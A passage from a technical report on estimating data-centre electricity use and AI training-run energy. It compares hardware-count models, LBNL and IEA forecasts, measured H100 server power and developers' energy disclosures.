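|---|---|---|---|
| Masanet and colleagues | 194 TWh | 205 TWh | not estimated |
| Borderstep | 223 TWh | 310–330 TWh | 400 TWh |

Mining accounts for 70 to 90 TWh of the 195 TWh gap in 2018, a bit less than half. With mining excluded, Borderstep's estimate is still 51% to 61% higher. The two estimates were 15% apart for 2010, so most of the remaining disagreement is about growth. Masanet and colleagues estimate that energy use rose by 6% from 2010 to 2018, while Borderstep estimates a rise of 40% or more.

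Assumptions about old equipment probably explain much of this. *Data centers 2018. Efficiency gains are not enough* (Hintemann, 2020) estimated that German data centres used 14 TWh in 2018, 6% more than in 2017. The recount found that the world's use grew by the same percentage over eight years. *Rechenzentren 2021* (Hintemann and Hinterholzer) found that German use rose further to 17 TWh in 2021 and noted that traditional data centres, which companies run for themselves, still held a large share of German capacity.

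Old data centres affect a hardware count in two main ways. If companies replace servers after six years instead of four, the same yearly shipments support an installed base 50% larger. If the servers are in buildings with a PUE of 1.9 instead of 1.25, the total is 52% higher. Either of these hypothetical differences would roughly close the remaining gap.

Each group also started from the country it knew best. Borderstep studied Germany in detail and scaled the results up to the world, although Germany has only about 5% of the world's data centres. Masanet and colleagues started from a model of the United States, which had about half of all hyperscale sites in 2021 and so gained more than most countries from their efficiency. They used a different PUE for each region, but starting from the United States could still lead them to overestimate how modern the world's data centres were, while starting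 from Germany could lead Borderstep to underestimate it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each assumption contributes to an estimate. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) links to the full spreadsheet behind the recount. Kamiya and Coroamă rated Borderstep's work slightly lower because they found limited detail on its global assumptions.

Other evidence favours the lower figure, though not decisively. Jens Malmodin of Ericsson and his colleagues estimated 223 TWh for 2020, using electricity data from large operators that they thought covered about half of the world's data centres. Mytton, however, cites work for the European Union that put its members' data centres at 104 TWh in 2020, which would make a global total of about 200 TWh look low. But that figure was a projection made in 2017, and Kamiya and Coroamă put all of Europe at only 55 to 80 TWh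 in 2023.

### What company reports showed after 2018

The more serious challenge to the recount comes from its projection for 2023. Masanet and colleagues projected that the world's data centres would use about 210 TWh that year if current trends continued. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that they used 300 to 380 TWh, so the projection was 30% to 45% too low.

Their evidence includes electricity figures published by 60 of the largest operators, whose data centres together used twice as much in 2023 as in 2018. The four largest companies more than tripled their total use, from around 35 TWh to over 110 TWh, and data centres probably accounted for about 80% of that use.

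Company figures are closer to metering than any model is, but they can be misleading about the world's total. When a bank moves its software from its own server room to Amazon's cloud, Amazon's electricity use rises and the bank's falls. During the 2010s, cloud companies could therefore report rapid growth in electricity use while the world's total barely changed. Such growth is consistent with the recount's figures up to 2018, which Kamiya and Coroamă accept. It became evidence against the projection only when the companies' use rose by more than everyone else's fell.

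The company figures also pose a problem for Borderstep. If data centres had already used 310 to 330 TWh in 2018, an estimate of 300 to 380 TWh for 2023 allows for little growth. Yet the largest operators doubled their use. Both could be true only if smaller data centres cut their use sharply, but Borderstep's own work on Germany suggests that smaller centres were still an important part of the industry.

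Masanet and Lei, who both worked on the recount, warned in 2020 that computing-intensive applications, "AI in particular", could start to outpace efficiency gains. Tasoff, in *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, quotes Masanet as saying that there was probably enough efficiency potential left for several more years, but that energy use might rise sharply later in the decade. The estimate of several more years now looks optimistic, since Kamiya and Coroamă put average growth in energy use from 2018 to 2023 at 8% to 13% a year.

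Some of the earlier gains came from fixing basic cooling problems, which saves a lot of energy but can only be done once. In Data Center Dynamics' *Don't look to the past for tomorrow's data center efficiencies*, Arman Shehabi, who also co-wrote the recount, remembers visiting a data centre in 2005 where air conditioners stood in random places and desk fans mixed hot and cold air. He compares it to a refrigerator without a door.

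Andrae had made a similar argument in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, objecting that many studies overestimated future savings and assumed that chips would keep improving at the old rate "forever". By then he had cut his own expected figure for 2030 from 2,967 to 974 TWh. His revised figures were 299 TWh for 2020, 320 TWh for 2023 and 412 TWh for 2025. The 2023 figure is within Kamiya and Coroamă's range and much closer to their estimate than the recount's projection is. This only partly vindicates him, because his figure for 2020 was probably too high and his model still relied on traffic. But it does show that the recount estimated past energy use better than it predicted future use.

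### What failed, and what it means for training energy

The estimates corrected in 2020 were extrapolated from trends, not metered. Nobody in the dispute compared a facility's metered energy use with an estimate based on a count of its hardware, so the correction is no reason to trust hardware counts over meters.

If anything, the episode mildly supports metering. Malmodin and colleagues relied heavily on operators' own electricity data, and their estimate came close to the recount, while two careful hardware counts differed by more than half even after removing cryptocurrency mining. Company reports later showed growth that the recount's projection had missed. Ireland now publishes metered totals for its data centres, which Mytton and Ashtine recommend using to check hardware models.

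People who project the energy of a training run from the growth in computation usually multiply the energy of an earlier run by the increase in operations. This is better than scaling with traffic, because every operation uses energy. But it assumes that energy per operation stays constant, which is a stronger assumption than Andrae and Edler made. For data centres in general, Kamiya and Coroamă list it as poor practice to combine a past figure for energy per unit of service with a forecast of future demand.

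Training also differs from the ordinary computing of the 2010s in where energy can be saved. Virtualization helped because most servers were idle most of the time. In the example H100 training server, eliminating idling would save at most about 6% of the energy. Cutting PUE from 1.145 to a perfect 1.0 would save another 13%. Together, the two could reduce the energy of a training run by about 18%. Any larger saving has to come from reducing the energy that the working hardware uses per operation, which depends on the chips, the number formats and how well the software uses them.

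A projection for training therefore depends on fewer quantities than one for the whole sector, but it is very sensitive to one of them, the rate at which operations per joule improve. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh and 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how much energy another developer would need to perform ten times as many operations two years later, at different rates of improvement.

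| Yearly improvement in operations per joule | Energy for 5 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| None | 3,100 GWh |
| 20% | 2,150 GWh |
| 40% | 1,580 GWh |
| 60% | 1,210 GWh |

Epoch AI estimates the trend for leading chips at 40%. A checker who used the old ratio would expect 3,100 GWh and might accuse an honest developer of hiding half its energy use. The same mistake would help a dishonest developer if the checker estimated operations from metered energy, because the estimate would be only about half the true number.

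A checker can avoid most of this by estimating energy per operation for the chips and number formats used in the run. Where that information is missing, a range of improvement rates is safer than a single rate, and the range should widen quickly with the age of the reference run. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a five-year-old ratio is wrong by a factor of more than five.

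## How the hardware counts were revised once AI servers spread

LBNL has counted American data-centre hardware several times, and each new edition corrects the previous one. The 2016, 2024 and 2026 editions differ in their figures for past years as well as in their projections.

### Three editions of one model

| Edition | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 edition | 70 TWh | – | – | – | 73 TWh in 2020 |
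| 2024 edition | 58 TWh | 76 TWh | 176 TWh | – | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| 2026 update | – | – | about 168 TWh | 192 TWh | 464 TWh in 2028, 649 TWh in 2030 |

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) projected that data-centre energy use would grow by only 4% from 2014 to 2020, as it had from 2010 to 2014. Server shipments had risen by 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, by 5% a year from 2005 to 2010, and by 3% a year after that. They assumed that shipments would keep growing by 3% a year until 2020 and that more efficient equipment would offset most of the resulting increase in energy use. All their other scenarios for the years ahead had lower energy use, in one case about 40 TWh.

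Shehabi and colleagues report that by 2018 actual use was above all of these scenarios, and they attribute this to the rise of AI, which the 2016 edition missed. AI is only part of the explanation, because servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and so probably account for little of the 18 TWh increase between 2014 and 2018. Between 2014 and 2023, the energy use of ordinary servers also rose from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh, while that of AI servers rose from almost nothing to over 40 TWh.

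The estimate for 2014 itself fell from 70 to 58 TWh, or by 17%. No new technology can explain this, because 2014 was over when LBNL made both estimates. Shehabi and colleagues give several reasons:

- Updated data showed that manufacturers had shipped a few per cent fewer servers.
- More detailed data on floor space and racks put more servers in small and in-house data centres, where they do less work and so draw less power.
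- The 2016 edition had estimated the power of the largest servers by applying a yearly growth rate over a very long period. The result was far above that of any server that manufacturers went on to sell.
- The new cooling model assumed that equipment works as designed, which lowered PUE.

The error with the largest servers was an extrapolation in a hardware count. There were few such servers, but Shehabi and colleagues say the inflated wattages still raised the total meaningfully.

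They attribute about a third of the difference for 2014 to the electricity used by servers. Much of the rest comes from PUE, which they explain less convincingly. One reason they give for the lower PUE is that fewer servers had moved to hyperscale data centres than they had thought. But hyperscale sites have some of the lowest PUEs in their model, so this should have raised the average. The fall must therefore come from their assumption that cooling works as designed, which they acknowledge is rarely true, so part of the revision to the 2014 estimate may be a new error.

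The 2016 projection for 2018 came close to the later estimate because two errors partly cancelled out. It implied about 72 TWh, 5% below the later estimate of 76 TWh. If the later estimate is right, the projection started 12 TWh too high and put growth at 2% or 3% over four years in which use grew by 31%.

The 2026 update also slightly lowers the estimates for recent years. Smith and colleagues put growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. Comparing the 2024 edition's 176 TWh for 2023 with the update's 192 TWh for 2024 therefore gives growth of only 9%.

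In a talk about the LBNL series, *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025) said that in 2007 energy use had doubled in five years, and LBNL asked whether it would double again. In 2016 use had been nearly flat for six years, and LBNL asked whether it would stay flat. Both times the trend changed soon afterwards. Shehabi thinks that chip orders and construction sites can support a forecast for three or four years, and that longer forecasts are "anyone's guess".

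### What the 2026 update changed

Smith and colleagues kept the model's structure but replaced many of its inputs. The main changes are below, along with whether each raises or lowers the estimate.

| Change | Direction |
|---|---|
| Fewer GPUs reported as shipped in 2023 and 2024 | Down |
| Inference utilization cut from 40% to the level of ordinary corporate servers | Down |
| Custom AI chips added | Up |
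| AI servers last 5 years instead of 5.7 | Down, mostly after 2024 |
| Training and inference split by power instead of by number of servers | Either |
| Newer chips with higher rated power | Up |

Smith and colleagues attribute the lower figures for past years mainly to the first change, along with the new assumptions about inference. A market analyst's count of past sales can change after the year has ended, as the shipment figures for 2023 and 2024 did.

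Cutting the assumed inference utilization from 40% to 20% would lower the average power of the eight-GPU H100 server in the earlier example from 4.3 kW to 3.2 kW, or by about a quarter. In the 2024 edition, inference accounted for nearly 60% of the energy used by AI servers in 2023, or about 24 TWh. Reducing that by a quarter and allowing for cooling would remove around 7 TWh, almost as much as the whole revision for 2023. Both utilization figures were based on advice from industry experts, and LBNL had no measurements to check either.

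Including custom chips has the opposite effect. The 2024 edition counted only GPUs as AI chips, although custom chips made up 27% of shipments in 2024. The custom chips shipped that year would use about 3 TWh annually, including cooling, assuming six chips per server and an average of 950 watts per server. The net effect on the total is probably smaller, because the 2024 edition would have counted many of these servers as ordinary ones.

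The same change hardly affected the estimates for past years, but it matters much more for 2030. Smith and colleagues found that 15% more custom chips would add 15 TWh, which implies that all custom chips account for about 100 TWh of the 649 TWh forecast for that year.

The new lifetime also has little effect on estimates for past years. The 2024 edition assumed a lifetime of 4.4 years for all servers until 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. A five-year lifetime for AI servers retires the oldest ones a little earlier, but few were that old in 2024. The effect is larger by 2030, because the servers retired early will be those from 2025, when shipments were much larger.

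The split between training and inference is the hardest change to assess. LBNL used to divide AI servers by number and now divides them by power. For example, at a site with 20 training servers that draw 10 kW each and 80 inference servers that draw 2.5 kW each, training accounts for 20% of the servers but half of the power. If the training servers are 80% utilized and the inference servers 20%, average utilization is 32% when weighted by number and 50% when weighted by power. The new method alone would therefore raise the estimate wherever training servers draw more power each than inference servers.

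But LBNL also lowered its forecast of how much AI servers will be used for training. The 2024 edition projected that training would use 50% to 53% of AI server energy by 2028. The update projects that training's share of AI server power will fall to about 20% by 2030. More inference means lower average utilization, which reduces the estimate.

After these changes, the forecast for 2028 is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the range in the 2024 edition. The agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because their inputs are so different.

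### Fewer and larger chips

The forecast for the number of AI chips changed more than the forecast for energy. Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of IDC's data and found that expected shipments for 2030 had fallen by as much as half since the 2024 edition. But IDC's forecast of revenue from those chips rose substantially over the second half of 2025. The industry was moving towards fewer, more powerful and more expensive units.

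A GPU contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Manufacturers can put more dies, or larger ones, into each GPU. The supply of dies limits production, so IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the dies. A future GPU with twice as much silicon as a B300 counts as two. LBNL uses the same unit because power rises with die size.

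LBNL's forecast of 19 million AI chips shipped in 2030 is therefore partly a measure of silicon, and the number of physical devices could be lower. The new unit doesn't explain the whole reduction. Smith and colleagues attribute some of the revisions to it and say the forecasts also change often for other reasons.

A regulation based on the number of chips would have the same problem. Suppose a law covers any site with at least 100,000 AI chips, and one site has 120,000 chips, each with one die and rated at 700 watts. If its owner replaces them with 60,000 chips, each with two such dies and rated at 1,400 watts, the law no longer covers the site, even though the chips' total rated power is still 84 megawatts.

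| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Number of dies | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Rated power of all chips | 84 MW | 84 MW |
| Energy per chip at full power for a year | 6.1 MWh | 12.3 MWh |
| Covered by the law | Yes | No |

The site has as much silicon as before and can draw as much power, but the law no longer applies to it.

A standard figure for energy per chip would become outdated in the opposite direction. An inspector who multiplied the new chip count by the old 6.1 MWh would get 368 GWh a year at full power, but the true figure is 736 GWh. The inspector would then think that an honest report was twice as high as it should be, and that a developer reporting half its energy use was telling the truth.

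Total rated power or total die area would be a steadier basis for a rule about hardware than a count of servers or racks. LBNL counts a rack of 72 GPUs as 18 servers, but another agency might reasonably count it as one machine. The amount of power packed into AI servers also rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Even rated power and die area would not track computation for long, because newer chips do more operations per joule.

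### Two forecasts for 2030

Smith and colleagues compare their projection with one that the IEA published in early 2025, which used a broadly similar method. They give the IEA's figure for American data centres in 2030 as about 430 TWh. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* gives the IEA's figure as 425 TWh, 130% more than in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2030 | Average growth per year |
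|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025) | 183 TWh | 425 TWh | 15% |
| LBNL (2026) | 192 TWh | 649 TWh | 22.5% |

The estimates differ by 5% for 2024 and by 53% for 2030. If the IEA had started from LBNL's 192 TWh and kept its own growth rate, its 2030 estimate would have been about 446 TWh. The different starting points therefore account for only about a tenth of the 2030 gap.

Newer IEA figures don't close the gap. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026), the agency reviewed the boom in investment and kept its central projection for the world at about 950 TWh in 2030. If LBNL is right about the United States, that leaves about 300 TWh for all other countries combined. By the IEA's figures, those countries used about 230 TWh in 2024, so their use could grow by only about 30% in six years.

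The IEA's forecasts for total electricity use also imply less data-centre growth than LBNL projects. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total American electricity use will rise by more than 420 TWh over five years. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes around half of that increase, or roughly 210 TWh, to data centres. LBNL projects that data centres alone will add about 415 TWh between 2025 and 2030, nearly as much as the IEA expects for the whole country.

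Smith and colleagues think the gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip and server shipments. A rough calculation supports this view. LBNL expects AI servers to use 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 2.1 kW on average for each of the 19 million AI servers it projects. At LBNL's utilization and power settings, this implies a rating of about 5.8 kW per server. LBNL also expects manufacturers to ship 4.4 million servers with AI chips to the United States in 2030. At that rating, those servers would total about 26 GW, compared with about 20 GW a year for the entire world in the IEA's central case.

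LBNL's assumption that every custom chip goes to an American data centre contributes little to the gap. Even if half went abroad, the 2030 total would fall by only about 50 TWh.

The two organisations also treat physical limits differently. The IEA considered shortages of memory chips, which it expects to last until at least late 2027, and waits of five to ten years for grid connections in many places. Smith and colleagues did not model changes in supply chains or power availability. Their model also counts a server as running from the year the manufacturer ships it, so it will overestimate energy use if some servers have to wait for a building or a grid connection, even when the shipment figures are correct.

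These limits make the IEA's lower figure somewhat more plausible for the next few years, although the agency's central projection has hardly changed since early 2025 while planned investment has risen sharply. EPRI's range for 2030, roughly 390 to 800 TWh, covers both.

The forecasts should diverge quickly. LBNL's growth rates imply about 300 TWh for 2026, while steady growth at the IEA's average rate would give about 240 TWh. No one meters the national total, so researchers may have to compare the forecasts with another hardware count, which will rely on the same kind of shipment data.

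### When a developer restates its training energy

LBNL revised its figures for three reasons, and a developer might give any of them for changing a figure it had already reported. Better data about the past lowered the estimate for 2014. New technology made the projection for 2020 wrong but did not affect the 2014 estimate. LBNL also added custom chips to the count, which changed the system boundary.

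A revision based on new technology is the easiest to assess, because new technology cannot change the energy used by a training run that has already finished. More efficient chips may reduce the energy used by the developer's next run, but they are not a valid reason to lower the figure for an old one.

Better data and a changed boundary are harder to tell apart. A developer might report 300 GWh for a training run and later lower the figure to 240 GWh. The table shows three possible reasons for the change and, for each, what else should change in the developer's records.

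| Reason for the lower figure | Chip-hours | Operations | Reported energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power replaces an assumption that was too high | Same | Same | 20% lower |
| The new figure leaves out cooling and power losses, with a PUE of 1.25 | Same | Same | 20% lower |
| The new figure leaves out test runs that did a fifth of the work | 20% lower | 20% lower | Same |

If the developer has left out test runs, the reported operations fall along with the energy. Better power measurements and leaving out the cooling would both give the same revised total, so the inspector has to ask for the IT energy to tell them apart. At a PUE of 1.25, the original 300 GWh included 240 GWh of IT energy. Better power measurements would reduce this to 192 GWh, but leaving out the cooling would not change it.

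A developer could also replace one assumption with another, as LBNL did for inference. It might say that its chips had averaged 60% of their rated power instead of 75%, which would produce the same 20% reduction. LBNL had no measurements to use, but a developer can record the power of its own servers during training. An inspector should ask for those records and not treat a new assumption as better data.

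The size of a revision is weak evidence of whether it is honest. LBNL changed its estimate for 2014 by 17% with no apparent motive to mislead. A small net revision can also hide large changes that offset each other, as when LBNL added custom chips and cut inference utilization in the same update. An inspector can guard against this by asking the developer to recalculate the old run's energy with one change at a time.

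## Measured power of AI servers and the energy of a single training run

The operating power of a training server is one of the few measured inputs to LBNL's model, and anyone checking the energy of a single run also needs it. Developers usually know how many GPU-hours a run took (a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour). Converting GPU-hours to energy requires a power figure, and the choice of figure can change the result by a factor of two.

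### What a working H100 server draws

Newkirk and colleagues combined power measurements from two sources. The first was the same Brookhaven server that LBNL used for its idle figure, where the rack's power distribution units recorded the draw of the whole machine. The second was Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that published power logs with its results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for runs on 1, 8 or 64 similar servers. The combined data contain 116,646 readings from nine workloads, six of which are shown in the table.

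| Model trained | Servers | Duration | Average power per server | Share of 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, language | 1 | 8 hours | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Llama 70B, language | 8 | 5 minutes | 7.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B, language | 64 | 57 minutes | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Llama 70B, language | 64 | 2 minutes | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| ResNet, images, large batches | 1 | 5 hours | 5.76 kW | 56% |
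| ResNet, images, small batches | 1 | 27 hours | 4.60 kW | 45% |

The 76% in the earlier server example is the highest average of any workload. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* also describes a stress test on the Brookhaven server, using programs that keep the GPUs and ordinary processors as busy as possible. The server drew only 8.43 kW, or 83% of its rating, so better software would not have closed much of the gap between 76% and the full rating.

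A training run that draws less power can still use more energy. The two ResNet runs in the table each made 200 passes through the same images. The run with small batches drew less power but took five times as long, so it used 123 kWh, compared with 30 kWh for the other run.

Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power, $P$, from the number of operations it performs in one training step, $x$:

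$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + \beta \, \frac{\log_{10} x}{5.11 + \log_{10} x}$$

Idle power is 1.86 kW, and $\beta$ is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image classifiers. The curve is very flat in the relevant range. The Llama 13B run had about 2,600 times as many operations per server in each step as the 64-server Llama 70B run, but the formula predicts 7.3 kW for the 13B run and 7.0 kW for the 70B run. A larger step also takes longer, so $x$ describes the size of the job, not its speed. The formula can therefore estimate the power of a known workload, but a checker cannot use it to work out the number of operations from the power.

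Multiplying the predicted power by a run's duration gave energy estimates that were wrong by 11.4% on average. The average error was 27% when using the combined ratings of the eight GPUs, which leaves out the rest of the server, and 37% when using the rating of the whole server. For a hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 H100s, the server rating would overstate energy use by an estimated 19 GWh, or nearly 40%.

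The formula was even more accurate on four runs left out of the fit, with an average error of 5.4%, but none of them used more than nine servers. The small-batch ResNet run was also excluded from the fit, because its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time. Excluding it is reasonable for describing well-run training, but the formula would put that run at about 6.2 kW, 35% above the true figure. It would similarly make the GPU-hours a developer reports for a badly run job look more productive than they were.

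The study's main weakness is that it covers so little hardware. Brookhaven measured one server, and the largest benchmark run used 512 GPUs for less than an hour. Commercial developers train for months on tens of thousands of GPUs, with more networking and with GPUs that spend more time waiting for other machines. The study also covers only the H100, and Newkirk and colleagues warn that the type of cooling can change a server's power.

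More recently, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reported power readings taken ten times a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. The readings come from sensors built into the chips rather than a separate meter. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its GPU sensors are accurate to within 5%. Vercellino and colleagues found evidence that Intel's processor readings are accurate, but found none for AMD's processors, which their servers use.

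### Software readings against a meter

Developers often measure a run with software that collects these built-in readings. CodeCarbon, a free and widely used program, samples the power of the GPU and the main processor at short intervals and adds it up over time to estimate the energy used. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared its results with those of a basic energy meter plugged in between a workstation and the wall socket, with a camera recording the meter's display.

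Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on the single-GPU workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the pattern of the meter readings but were consistently 20% to 30% too low. It could not measure the power supply's losses or the energy used by the cooling and peripheral devices.

He also tested a simpler method that multiplies running time by a fixed 300 watts for the GPU. Its errors ranged from −40% to +40%. It overstated the energy of small models and understated that of large ones. The most demanding large model drew 534 watts at the wall.

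CodeCarbon's error is easier to correct than the fixed-power method's because it always has the same sign. If a reading of 100 MWh were 20% to 30% too low, the true figure would be 125 to 143 MWh. Correcting a fixed-power estimate requires already knowing how heavily the model uses the chip.

Fischer's percentages may not apply to a training cluster, because he tested only inference on a single workstation. Still, a gap of this size would not be surprising in an H100 server. The eight GPUs in the Brookhaven server have a combined rating of 5.6 kW, so when the server averaged 7.79 kW, at least 28% of the power went to other components.

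### From GPU-hours to energy

The usual recipe for a training run's energy is:

$$E = \text{GPU-hours} \times \text{power per GPU} \times \text{PUE}$$

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring the average power per chip, including the chip's share of the power used by its server's memory, fans, processors and network connections. Many developers use the chip's rated power instead because anyone can look it up.

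Estimating a training run's energy from the rated power of its GPUs overstates what the GPUs use, because a GPU usually draws less than its rating. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged a little over 600 watts per H100 during active training, against a rating of 700. But the method also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server, which is an error in the opposite direction.

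A chip's rated power can overstate or understate the power used in training, depending on the hardware. Patterson and colleagues report that Google's TPU v3 chips, which are rated at 450 watts, averaged 310 watts each while training the language model T5, including the rest of the server. The Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3 are rated at 300 watts and averaged 330. The rating was therefore 45% too high for T5 and 9% too low for GPT-3.

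Consider a run of 10^26 operations on H100s. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it averages 40% of that peak over the run:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

The table shows the energy for those GPU-hours at different power figures. The measured server is the one that averaged 7.79 kW, and the PUE is LBNL's 1.145 for AI facilities.

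| Power figure | Power per GPU | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rating alone | 700 W | 49 GWh |
| Chip rating with PUE (the usual recipe) | 802 W | 56 GWh |
| Measured server | 974 W | 68 GWh |
| Measured server with PUE | 1,115 W | 78 GWh |
| Rated server with PUE | 1,460 W | 102 GWh |

The usual method gives a total 28% below the estimate based on measured server power, while using the server's rated power gives a total 31% above it. Unless the developer stated its method, a reader could not tell whether a reported 56 GWh was for this run or for one with 28% fewer operations.

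Even 78 GWh may be low for a large cluster. The 7.79 kW comes from a server that trained a model by itself, with no switches linking it to others. Applying Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 for networking would raise the total to 89 GWh. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out at 1.26 kWh per GPU-hour, which would give 88 GWh. But the 64-server GPT-3 run averaged only 7.67 kW per server, including an estimated share of the network, which would give 77 GWh. A range of 77 to 89 GWh seems fair.

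The assumed 40% of peak speed affects the estimate more than anything above. At the same power, the run would use 104 GWh at 30% of peak (93 million GPU-hours) and 62 GWh at 50%. Power readings do little to show which percentage is right, because a chip can be busy almost all the time and still perform far fewer operations than it could at peak. The GPUs in Brookhaven's Llama run were 93% utilized by their own measure, which counts time spent working, not operations completed. Patterson and colleagues found that GPT-3's chips reached 20% of their peak speed and that Google's TPU v3 chips reached 28% to 39%.

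Estimating a training run's energy from GPU-hours also requires a complete list of those hours. If a fault destroys some work and the developer repeats it, the electricity meter records both attempts, but a count of the operations behind the finished model may include only one. Abandoned runs and preliminary experiments are also easy to leave out.

### An outside estimate that was 88 times too high

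The best-known outside estimate of training energy was wrong because of a missing figure for chip power and a misunderstanding about the models' size. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the energy used to train several language models. They trained the models for up to a day on their own GPUs, measured the power, and multiplied it by the training time in the original papers and by a PUE of 1.58.

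One of their cases was a neural architecture search, in which a program tests many possible designs for a model. Google researchers had used one to find a design called the Evolved Transformer, and had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues knew that a large version of the standard Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. They scaled this up:

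$$\frac{979{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \times 84 \approx 274{,}120 \text{ hours}$$

The estimated energy use was 656 MWh, based on a power draw of 1,515 watts for the eight GPUs and their server and adjusted for the PUE. This corresponds to an estimated 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Patterson and colleagues recalculated the figure from Google's records. The search had used 200 TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days at an average of 208 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10, for a total of 7.5 MWh. The earlier estimate of emissions was 88 times too high.

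Patterson and colleagues attribute a factor of 18.7 to model size. To save time, the Google researchers had tested designs on a small task and scaled up only the best ones, while the outside estimate assumed a full-size model at every step. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that this was hard to see from the original paper. The remaining factor of about 4.7 comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. The difference in PUE accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the chips account for a factor of about 3.3.

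Strubell and colleagues also calculated how long the search would take on Google's own chips, using the time for a smaller model. They got 32,623 hours, very close to the 32,640 that Google's records imply. But Google had not published how much power the chips drew, so the researchers gave no energy figure for them and used the GPU calculation instead. At 208 watts per chip, the shorter time would have given 10.7 MWh even with a PUE of 1.58, which is only 43% too high.

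The near match also makes the correction more believable. Most of the people who made it worked at Google, and one, David So, had led the original search, so they had an interest in a low figure. They also used records that outsiders could not inspect. But the number of steps was already public, and it fits the chip-hours they reported. The average power and PUE had no such outside support.

News reports then made the error worse by treating the estimate for the whole search as the estimate for training one model. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the large Transformer once took 201 kWh, about 3,000 times less than their figure for the search. Many later models can also use the architecture that a search finds.

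Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should publish measured energy use instead of leaving others to estimate it afterwards. But they saw "no way to verify the claims" about experiments that come before a final run.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Few developers have followed that advice. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of openly released models, checked ten releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that four gave GPU-hours and only one gave energy. Morrison and colleagues found that developers of proprietary models usually do not document energy use.

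The most detailed disclosures come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its OLMo models in full. For a 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues logged GPU power on one server throughout each run, then multiplied it by the number of servers and the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE). They estimated that the final training runs for a series of models used 913 MWh and that development used another 459 MWh. Logging captures changes that a fixed power rating misses, such as the drop to about 15% of maximum power whenever training paused to save a copy of the model. However, they counted only the GPUs, and they call the result a lower bound.

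In the second paper, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) studied the later Olmo 3 models. They again measured GPU power, but multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the other IT equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. They estimate that the final runs used 1,947 MWh. The usual method, which uses the chip's rated power and the same PUE, would have given about 1,250 MWh.

The factor of 1.74 comes from Epoch AI, not from measurements of the institute's own cluster. It implies about 1,090 watts of IT power per GPU, 12% above the highest server average that Newkirk and colleagues found. Networking could explain the difference. Applying the same factor to the 2025 figures would raise the energy figure for the final runs from 913 to about 1,590 MWh, even though the runs themselves would be unchanged.

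The choice of which work to count made a much larger difference. All the work on Olmo 3 used about 12.3 GWh, more than six times as much as the final runs. Development used about 8.3 GWh, and generating synthetic training data on a different supercomputer used about 2 GWh. Development accounted for 82% of GPU-hours, excluding data generation. If the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example had the same ratio of final to total GPU-hours, its 78 GWh would be part of a programme that used about 440 GWh.

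Olmo 3 also shows why rated power may become a worse guide to energy use. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model writes many answers and then learns from the ones that succeed. Some GPUs write the answers while others update the model. For Olmo 3, the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts, less than a third of their rating, while those that wrote the answers drew about 600 watts. A single energy figure per GPU-hour would be wrong for both groups, and the error in the total would depend on how the GPU-hours were split between them.

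Other developers used simpler methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, multiplies GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts for each module, which combines a GPU with a CPU and had a power limit of 660 watts. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) also uses 560 watts, but as the maximum power rating of a different chip, and its calculation includes a PUE of 1.04.

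| Disclosure | Source of the power figure | Rest of the IT equipment | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2025) | GPU readings from one server per run | Left out | 1.12 or 1.2 |
| Finnish ModernBERT (2025) | Maximum chip rating | Left out | 1.04 |
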